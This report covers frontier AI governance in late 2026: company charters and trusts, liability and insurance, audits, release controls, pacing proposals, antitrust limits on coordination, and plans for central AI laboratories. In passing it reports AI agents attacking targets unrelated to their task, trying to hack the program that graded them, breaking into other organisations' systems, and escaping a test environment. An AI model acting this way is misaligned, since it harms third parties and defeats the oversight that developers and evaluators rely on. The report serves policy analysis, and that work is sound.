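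In late 2024 OpenAI announced plans to change its structure. Critics called on the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. After the reorganisation of October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint every director. Its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions on safety. OpenAI removed the caps on returns and dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement.

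The foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust, which elects only four of seven directors. State attorneys general also supervise the foundation. They can enforce a charity's obligations on the public's behalf, and they required the foundation to focus on safety and security. Nobody has a similar power over an ordinary public benefit corporation.

However, nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board, so they would usually have to overrule themselves. The foundation also has a 26% stake in the company, which would be worth about $325 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion if new share issues haven't diluted it. Even selfless directors have a reason to care about the share price, because a charity can do a lot of good with that money. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake.

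### Founders without a safety charter

Google and Meta protect their leaders from investors but give them no special duty to the public. Weinberg and Pau (2026) report in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Mark Zuckerberg holds more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay notes that the motto was not legally binding.

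Zuckerberg has enough votes to delay a risky model for a year, and no shareholder could stop him. But the same votes protect him from shareholders who want more caution. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activist shareholders who had raised such issues at its annual meetings. Safety might have been better in that case if Zuckerberg had held fewer votes.

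Investors do not seem to mind founder control very much. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that since 1980, newly listed technology companies with unequal voting rights have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with equal voting rights trailed by 2.4 points. This suggests that a developer can insulate itself from shareholders and still raise money. It doesn't prove that founder control improves returns, because the most promising companies may be the ones that can insist on unequal votes.

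Axios thought Anthropic's public benefit status was a bigger commitment than Google's motto or OpenAI's foundation, and that it might lead some investors to value Anthropic's stock less highly. But the other listed public benefit corporations, such as the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller, so they offer little guidance on how investors would value a company worth $1.5 trillion.

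### The Ben & Jerry's problem

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that mission guardians, people with the power to override investors for the sake of a mission, can hurt both the investors and the mission. Gioino describes the paper and interviewed Fried about it.

The name comes from Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever let independent directors, who chose their own successors, protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence. Several American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in protest, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights.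 It later spun off its ice cream business.

Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe company, but by acting on this they lost their board seats, while Altman kept his job. Leading researchers who cared about safety also left, and Fried concludes that the attempt to increase safety reduced it.

The evidence for the general claim is thin, because Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have had such guardians, and Anthropic's have not faced a serious test. The loss to Unilever's investors is also hard to attribute. Its shares fell sharply in January 2022 after news of its failed bid for a division of the drug company GSK, a bid unrelated to ice cream. At OpenAI, Altman would have stayed in charge if the board had done nothing, so the damage was the loss of the directors and perhaps some of the researchers. That loss is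 serious, but it may show only that guardians need allies among the staff before they act.

Fried considers Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's because a large enough majority of investors could abolish the trust, and trustees who know this will push for safety without going too far. Morley and colleagues call this provision a failsafe for an experimental structure, and explain that the required majority rises over time as the company's technology grows more powerful.

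Whether such a failsafe is desirable depends on what the trust is for. If it exists to stop managers from panicking over one bad quarter, patient investors should be happy to leave it alone. But in the earlier example, where a precaution costs $20 billion and is worth $100 billion to society but only $10 billion to the owners, well-informed investors would vote against it, and trustees who feared abolition might never propose it. An investor veto therefore weakens the trust most where harm falls on outsiders, which is the problem Anthropic said it created the trust to address.

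The listing seems to have changed who holds this veto. Fried was speaking in June, before the founders had their 50.1%. If Mowshowitz reads the new rules correctly, the power to overrule the trust now belongs to the founders and employees. That should reassure anyone who worries mainly about outside investors. But in 2023 a chief executive with the staff's support defeated OpenAI's board, and Anthropic has given a similar alliance a formal vote.

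Fried thinks other companies might copy the structure if it works for 10 or 15 years. If Hubinger is right about the danger within the next decade, the results could come too late to help much.

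## Can customers, liability and regulation make safety pay?

Customers, courts and regulators can make caution more profitable, whereas a charter only settles who inside a company may choose it. Air travel is the best evidence that this works. Aircraft makers and airlines compete hard for profit, yet between February 2009 and January 2025 no major American airline had a crash that killed more than one passenger. A manufacturer cannot sell a new aircraft without a certificate, an airline that has a crash loses customers and pays damages, and public investigators publish what went wrong. The system can fail, as it did when Boeing misled its regulator about the 737 MAX. But hardly anyone concludes that a state monopoly should build all aircraft, and supporters of private AI development think similar pressures could work for AI companies.

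### The race to the top

In his November essay, Amodei argues that competition can spread good practice as well as bad. He says that rivals can copy safety techniques once a company has published them, and that responsible practices attract talented recruits and are sometimes rewarded by customers and journalists. He adds that published analyses of risk help the public to oversee the industry. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and says it is stronger than people think.

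The history of AI gives this some support. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human preferences, in which people choose between two outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. It was partly safety research, and all the leading developers have since used some version of it. But it also made chatbots far more useful, which gave companies a commercial reason to adopt it. Policies on dangerous capabilities also spread. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Those policies could delay a product without improving it, though the promises to pause have since weakened.

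Buyers probably care more about safety now than they did then, because they now give AI agents access to their own systems. According to Amodei, the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. A bank will pay extra to avoid an agent like that, so some alignment research now has paying customers.

However, the bank is paying to protect itself, and has much less reason to care whether the agent attacks somebody else unless a court might hold the bank responsible. It also judges an agent by its behaviour in ordinary work, which may not show how the agent would act if it were more capable or thought nobody was watching. Hardly any buyer pays for safeguards against biological weapons, and customers who want a better model sooner will pay a developer to hurry.

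Amodei also concedes that although leading the field gives a company more influence on its rivals, it makes the field move faster. The direct effect is probably small, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and another company would soon reach the same point. The indirect effect could be larger, because a successful leader spurs its rivals and draws investors into the industry.

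Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If Anthropic's presence has brought those capabilities forward by a year, its good influence on other companies must be worth about as much as a year of alignment research to make up for this. Nobody has measured the value of either. Amodei doesn't rely on Anthropic's example alone to influence other companies. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his warning that a single company breaking ranks could endanger the public, however careful the others were.

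### Making developers pay for harm

Liability turns harm to other people into an ordinary business cost. Suppose criminals might use a model to shut down a hospital network, causing $2 billion of damage, and a $15 million precaution would make this one percentage point less likely. If the developer would have to pay for the damage, the precaution saves it $20 million in expected damages, so it takes the precaution. No official needs to know which precaution is best, which is an advantage in AI because companies understand their products much better than regulators do.

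But victims would have to prove that the developer was careless and that the model made a difference, and much of the evidence would be in the developer's own records.

Liability also has a judgment-proof problem, which is that a company can't pay for harm beyond its means. A high share price makes a company seem able to pay more than it can. In September, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose Anthropic caused $400 billion of such damage. Its flotation value of $1.5 trillion consists mostly of hopes for future profit, and few investors would buy new shares in a company that had just caused such a disaster. If it could raise only $150 billion, its victims would recover less than 40% of their losses. Liability would compensate no one if AI killed everyone, because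 nobody would be left to sue.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay for catastrophes in advance, through extra damages for smaller accidents of the same kind. If a company's models caused 1,000 minor accidents for every disaster costing $5 trillion, each minor accident would carry an extra penalty of $5 billion. A large developer could afford that, and would have a strong reason to prevent even small failures. But nobody knows how many small accidents to expect for each catastrophe, and American courts would resist such large awards. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual harm would satisfy the constitution. An extra $5 billion for an accident that did $10 million of harm would be 500 times the harm.

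### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

Governments could instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Suppose a policy covers $50 billion of damage and the chance of a full payout is 1% a year. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the annual premium would be $500 million. A safety programme that cost $200 million a year and halved the risk would cut the premium by $250 million, so it would pay for itself within the year. Even a manager who ignores rare disasters would have a reason to fund it. The insurance requirement would also affect a start-up with only $1 billion in assets, which would otherwise have little reason to care whether it caused $2 billion or $50 billion of damage. Insurance would add little for a patient company that could easily pay the $50 billion, because it already has the right incentive up to that amount.

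The usual model is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because private companies would not build nuclear power stations without protection from huge claims. Each American plant must now carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, whoever caused it. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides how to handle any further losses.

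This arrangement gives each operator a stake in every other operator's safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the nuclear industry created a body to inspect plants and share lessons between them. The same idea could work for AI. If each of the five leading American developers had to contribute up to $100 billion after a disaster at any of them, together they could cover $500 billion, and a rival's carelessness could cost each of them money.

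Two features of the nuclear scheme would need to change. It caps each operator's liability, which helps build an industry but weakens the incentive to be careful. In the AI example, a company that could have paid the full $500 billion would pay only a fifth of it. A better scheme would take everything the responsible company could pay before turning to its rivals. The fund would also have to be far larger. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost 21.5 trillion yen, or about $190 billion, more than ten times what the American nuclear scheme could pay. Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry may be too small for an AI catastrophe. Insurance would therefore help most with serious accidents that society can survive, and less with the disasters that worry Hubinger and Coxon.

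### Audits, licences and speed limits

Managers are most tempted to cut spending that outsiders cannot see. An auditor can tell the board, investors and regulators whether a safety team received the chips it needed. For this reason, Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside developers with roughly the same access as employees. He points out that some bank regulators do something similar.

Dave Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that this comparison works against Amodei, because bank supervisors are there by government order and are backed by heavy fines. He asks who would pay the AI evaluators. If they earned as much as Anthropic's staff, their pay would come from the company's investors, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf expects the result to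 resemble the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000.

There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors can help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. A levy on AI developers could pay for evaluators in the same way. Rechecking their results would be harder, because there is no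 agreed instrument for measuring misalignment as there is for smoke.

The government can make safety a condition of doing business by requiring a licence. The company that refused a $20 billion precaution because it was worth only $10 billion to its owners would pay for the precaution if that were the only way to release a product worth $50 billion. This works even when the possible damage is far greater than the company's assets. But the regulator has to know which precautions matter, and requiring too little or too much is expensive. A licence for release also comes too late if the danger arises while a model is still being trained or used inside the company.

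A speed limit deals with racing directly. If every developer must wait before using a new model to build the next one, no developer loses its place by waiting. The limit has to cover every serious competitor, because otherwise those who are exempt will take the lead.

### The rules in late 2026

Most existing rules require developers to disclose information and test their models. Only the European Union's rules and the American release controls can keep a model off the market.

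| Measure | What developers should do | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
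| EU rules for general-purpose models, in force since August 2025 | Test the most capable models, reduce the risks they pose to society, secure them, and report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and since August 2026 the European Commission can order a model off the market |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Set up internal controls and checks, an outside audit and board oversight | None |
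| US release controls, since June 2026 | Let the government examine new models before general release | Delay or withdrawal |

California's fine under SB 53 is tiny for companies of this size. The average Anthropic employee's shares are worth more than 40 times as much. But the law turns a company's own safety promises into legal duties, which makes it riskier to break them quietly. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, and they can still change their frameworks if they publish and explain the changes. New York's original bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers dropped the ban from the final version. The European fine is large enough to matter, since a company with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe $1.5 billion.

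President Trump prefers voluntary measures. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he now uses for AI, together with the heads of Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Developers should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of it all. The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

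*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility. On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company, months before its models broke into other organisations' systems. If so, OpenAI already had people who noticed the problem, and more internal checking would not have been enough. The accord's outside auditor and board committee might have helped, but only if they could overrule management.

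### Licensing without a licensing law

The government has gone further than its voluntary approach suggests. In early June Trump signed an executive order on frontier models that expressly rejected "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued that the order nevertheless contained the beginnings of such a system, because it provided for a government benchmark to show when a model had become dangerous. Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing without authority from Congress.

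On 10 June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing. Two days later the government used its powers over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) recounts that people first wondered whether the government was singling Anthropic out. By the end of the month OpenAI was waiting for approval too. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes how OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, initially limited GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said it did not believe that this process "should become the long-term default".

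The administration reportedly completed its framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary in name only. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication *Lawfare*, Conner (2026) also described the framework as licensing in practice and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

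These episodes show that a government can, within days, stop a company worth more than a trillion dollars from selling its best product. That answers the worry that AI companies have become too powerful to regulate. But secret standards are a poor way to encourage safety investment, because a developer that doesn't know which tests it must pass can't easily prepare for them and may do better to spend its money on lobbyists. The controls also apply mainly to release, so a company can still train a dangerous model and use it internally.

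### Two plans for slowing down

Amodei's September essay set out three steps. Each developer would admit embedded evaluators, then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else and has since begun working with such evaluators. The second step needs government help, and Amodei's November essay turns it into five principles for legislation, which Stanton explains:

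1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
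3. All frontier developers would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. One form of this would be a waiting period before a much more capable model could help to build its successors.
5. Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second principle would close the gap in current American controls by covering models before release. Amodei also wants a well-defined procedure for any decision to block a model, which would have spared Anthropic some of its trouble in June. To stop China from catching up in the meantime, he would tighten controls on chip exports, block Chinese companies' remote use of data centres, and crack down on distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's output.

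OpenAI published its own plan the same day, 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the plan's two principles. Developers would share a limit on how capable AI may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would also have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

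OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a model that predicts words better has a lower perplexity. An evaluator could measure perplexity on a secret text during training, with little computation, and so could tell a developer when to stop. But two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they can do, because later training and better tools add skills that perplexity may not reflect. Perplexity also gives no direct comparison with people, who have long been worse than language models at guessing the next word.

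OpenAI's post leaves out where the first limit would be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies hold back only if they can see and respond to what their rivals do, so the plan would need these details to work. Amodei's proposal is stronger here because it would let a government say no. When an agent escaped from its test environment in September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also defends competition between developers, on the grounds that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

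### Why rivals cannot simply agree

Companies could adopt either plan immediately if they all agreed, but the agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, under what is called the rule of reason. But they automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, including those between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause closely resembles an agreement to limit output.

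A court might not accept safety as a defence either. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

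Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has found a remedy. The legal risk depends on how the scheme is designed. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low, but there is little reason to expect the others to follow. The risk is higher if each company signs a contract with the same auditor, and highest if the companies make a formal agreement with each other. Felstead points out that commitments, verification and penalties make a pause more reliable but also help to prove that an unlawful agreement exists.

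In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September 2026, four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some conversations about safety would need an antitrust waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat these statements as evidence that the companies knew the antitrust risk and went ahead.

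AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that a slowdown would harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction. If a court put the loss at $2 a month for 50 million subscribers, a year's slowdown would cost the companies $3.6 billion after tripling, which they could afford. An injunction would be worse for pacing, because it could forbid the companies from coordinating. The White House accord commits them to meet regularly on safety standards, but it might not protect them. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that informal approval from federal officials did not excuse oil companies that had fixed prices.

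AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson similarly said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption want barriers that protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

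Independent experts also mostly oppose an exemption, but many think the law allows some cooperation. Most of the antitrust specialists whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred official guidance, such as a Justice Department letter reviewing a specific plan in advance. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Lawfare published similar suggestions in March, and Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have several legal ways to work together on safety. Guidance may well be enough for sharing test results or research, but it is less likely to protect an agreement to hold back products.

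A statute would solve the problem more cleanly because, as Felstead notes, companies that stop because the law requires it are not conspiring. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to pacing only when it is voluntary and hardly matters when it is compulsory, so companies that sincerely want to slow down together have good reason to support regulation.

### Who should set the pace

Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting him design the remedy. In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. As an alternative to new rules on the industry's terms, Karpf cites former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's suggestion that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies responsible for the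 harm they cause.

In his November essay, Amodei rejects self-regulation as a complete solution and would let the government block a training run, so the charge that he trusts the industry to regulate itself does not fit. But Karpf's concern about self-interest still applies. A speed limit that applies equally to everyone suits whoever is in front, because it preserves the existing order. Rules are also easier to obey when they resemble one's own current practice. On the other hand, a waiting period before using new models for research would hold back the leader most, since the leader has the best model. The sensible test is whether a proposal would still bind Anthropic when Anthropic disliked the result, and the proposed government veto would.

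Congress could write such a law without leaving the details to the companies. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the political consequences of doing nothing. Time may be as large an obstacle as votes, since the six to twelve months that Amodei gave in September for a swarm able to take over the internet will run out between March and September 2027.

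## What kinds of central AI laboratory have been proposed?

Unlike the laws Amodei wants, which would change how companies build frontier AI, a central laboratory would change who builds it. People have proposed such laboratories for at least four reasons: to remove the profit motive, to stop developers racing each other, to give public researchers the means to study powerful AI, and to keep one country from falling behind another. A laboratory that serves one of these purposes may do nothing for the others, and one built to beat another country could make the race worse.

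### A shared institute for safety research

The mildest proposal would let the companies keep building the most advanced models themselves. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four bodies that states might create. One of them, the AI Safety Project, would work roughly as CERN does for physics. It would give leading safety researchers far more computing power and engineering help than a university can, and it would negotiate access to the companies' models.

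A publicly funded institute would address both the lack of public capacity and the neglect of safety work that is a public good. Suppose a reliable test for deception in AI models would cost $500 million to develop and would be worth $100 million to each of ten developers. No developer would pay for it alone, although together they would gain twice what it cost. Governments could pay the institute to develop the test and give it to everyone.

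But no company would have to use the test. Ho and colleagues also warned that the institute might draw safety experts away from the companies, where they can influence models under construction, and that the companies might refuse access to their models for fear of leaks. Chatham House, a London think tank, has outlined a similar body and thinks it would need its own data centres and high-performance computers. These would make the body less dependent on the companies' goodwill, but it would still have to ask them for the models most worth studying.

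### One developer instead of several

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at nearly all intellectual work. MAGIC's member states would fund it jointly, share the benefits and ban everyone else from developing advanced AI. Companies could still make narrow AI, such as a system that only predicts the shapes of proteins.

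As an exclusive project, MAGIC would directly address racing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, since it wins whatever it does. MAGIC would also take the most dangerous work away from profit-seeking companies. However, Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether states would agree to such a ban and how they would enforce it.

Brundage offers more of a route. His CERN for AI could end up in a similar position, but it would begin with a few companies and countries and proceed in four steps:

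1. The members develop chips and data centres that even the most capable foreign spies would struggle to break into.
2. They pool their safety research, test each other's models and agree on a plan for going further, including how large a risk of catastrophe is acceptable.
3. They combine computing power, engineers and technical secrets to build AI well beyond human ability.
4. They spread the benefits, for instance by giving people everywhere access to weaker versions of the AI.

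Security comes first because pooling everyone's secrets before the project could protect them would make them easier to steal. Brundage suggests that America's National Security Agency might regularly try to break in. In the second step, outside scientists could study the inner workings of the best models on site or through special software, without anyone publishing the weights.

The third step would probably make AI advance faster. If five equally large developers merged, they could use up to five times as many chips for a single training run, and each would learn tricks the others had kept secret. Brundage calls this the most dangerous step, but he suspects that even a fairly reckless version would be safer than companies scaling up separately with little preparation. His plan is quite different from a pause. It involves doing the safety work early and building a large lead, so that the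 project could stop without falling behind if something went wrong. How long it could stop would depend on how capable outside developers were.

Brundage wants the United States to lead from the start. Early members would include its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and countries important to chipmaking, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He hopes that every country will eventually join, and thinks the question of China must be addressed soon. Members would commit gradually. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Members could also sign promises that take effect only once enough others have signed.

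Brundage would keep the model weights secret but not the project as a whole, because he thinks excessive secrecy would deprive it of useful criticism and make other countries race harder. He would leave smaller AI models alone. Whether a rival could legally build a frontier model would depend on how much progress the coalition had made by then.

The plan is weakest on profit, because Brundage has not worked out how his project would sell what it invents. If the member companies split the revenue, they would all earn more from an earlier release, so they could again feel pressure to hurry even though they were no longer racing each other.

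### Joint ventures between governments and companies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the AI companies. His argument starts with cost. If past trends continued, a data centre for a frontier training run in 2030 would need tens of millions of chips, as much electricity as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield thought that a trillion-dollar cluster would probably be beyond any company and would need a state. Since then, Anthropic alone has committed to spending $900 billion over several years. His forecast of rising costs looks good, but private investors have been willing to pay more than he assumed.

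The partnership would start with a pilot. It would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a data centre in the United States and train one frontier model there under strict testing. If that went well, it would repeat the exercise every year or two on a larger scale and eventually absorb the remaining private projects.

Belfield's proposal would still allow private companies to train frontier models, but chip makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, or only to the partnership. After using the chips for training, the partnership would pass them on to licensed companies, which could build smaller models or adapt the partnership's own. Everyone else would always be working with older chips, so the partnership would amount to an exclusive project for as long as new chips gave a decisive advantage.

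Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These are one person's judgements, and those on legitimacy and misuse look generous. They rest partly on several governments being involved, yet Belfield also expects the US government to make the decisions and only consult its allies. The allies' main power would be to leave, a threat that would carry some weight because the project would need Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese chips.

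The partnership is meant to reduce racing among American companies by bringing them together, and racing with China by giving the allies a large enough lead that they could be careful. China would stay outside, without access to the best chips, although the partnership might share some test results to reassure it. The proposal lets companies make a profit because Belfield thinks they would not take part willingly otherwise.

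Forethought, a research group in Oxford, proposes a more commercial model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was an international organisation through which many countries jointly owned communications satellites and voted in proportion to their investment. Forethought argues that Intelsat is a closer match for an AGI project than CERN or the Manhattan Project, because people will probably use AGI mainly for business rather than science or war.

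An Intelsat for AGI would address national rivalry by letting countries that would otherwise fear American AI own part of the project and have some say in its development. But the profit motive would remain, and governments would share it. A government with a tenth of the shares would receive a tenth of the profits, so it might be as impatient for the next model as private investors are.

### A European laboratory

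In Europe, the usual worry is that the continent has no leading AI developer. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in July 2024 that she would propose pooling Europe's resources in a research council "similar to the approach taken with CERN", as The Next Web (2024) reported. The most detailed plans for such an institution come from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank.

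Its first report, *CERN for AI* by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, put the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. The central estimate breaks down as follows.

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure | €6.5 billion |
| Equipment connecting the chips | €5 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion |
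| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion |

Juijn and colleagues chose the number of chips so that the laboratory could compete with leading companies by 2026. That goal is no longer realistic, since the laboratory's whole budget is about 4% of Anthropic's spending commitments. The staff budget would pay 3,000 people an average of €500,000 a year, which is generous for a public body but small compared with the shares that Anthropic's staff hold.

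Juijn and colleagues want the laboratory to pursue different research from American companies, which would make the size of its budget matter less. They think that companies mostly copy each other and follow the easiest path, which is unlikely to lead to AI that people can trust. The laboratory would run three to ten programmes on neglected approaches. One might try to build systems that provably cannot act outside set limits, and another might study what happens inside existing models. Most would probably fail, but a public laboratory can accept failure more easily than a company whose investors expect a product.

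The researchers would work mainly in one place, and the chips would be housed on one to five large campuses. Spreading the chips across every member country would please more governments, but the longer distances would slow the constant, high-speed exchange of data that training requires. Most research would be open. A second, more secure tier would handle dangerous models and sensitive work such as cyber defence.

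CFG's second report, *Building CERN for AI* (2025), developed this idea into a plan for an institution. The plan borrows from ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors would have five to seven years and a lot of freedom to pursue an ambitious goal through universities and companies across Europe. In-house teams would do the sensitive work and train large models. The founding members would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Their representatives would control the board, and companies could only advise.

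The laboratory would still have commercial goals. CFG wants it to improve Europe's competitiveness from the first day, and expects it to license models and rent out spare chips. To keep short-term projects from crowding out other work, CFG would reserve at least a quarter of computing and staff spending for basic research on making AI reliable and understandable. This is a sensible safeguard against the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which people neglect work that can't be measured. But the need for this safeguard suggests that public ownership alone doesn't make a laboratory willing to wait for results.

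CFG's laboratory would address a lack of public capacity and Europe's dependence on other countries. It would not slow AI companies down, but CFG hopes its safety practices would lead them to compete on safety.

In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, call for a much closer copy of CERN. They complain that the Commission has attached CERN's name to supercomputers and research grants that have little in common with it. They credit CERN's success to six features. An international treaty established it and secures its funding for decades. It takes only public money, and no company or single government controls it. Each member country sends one scientist and one political delegate to its governing body. It brings people and equipment together in one place, and visiting researchers take what they learn back home.

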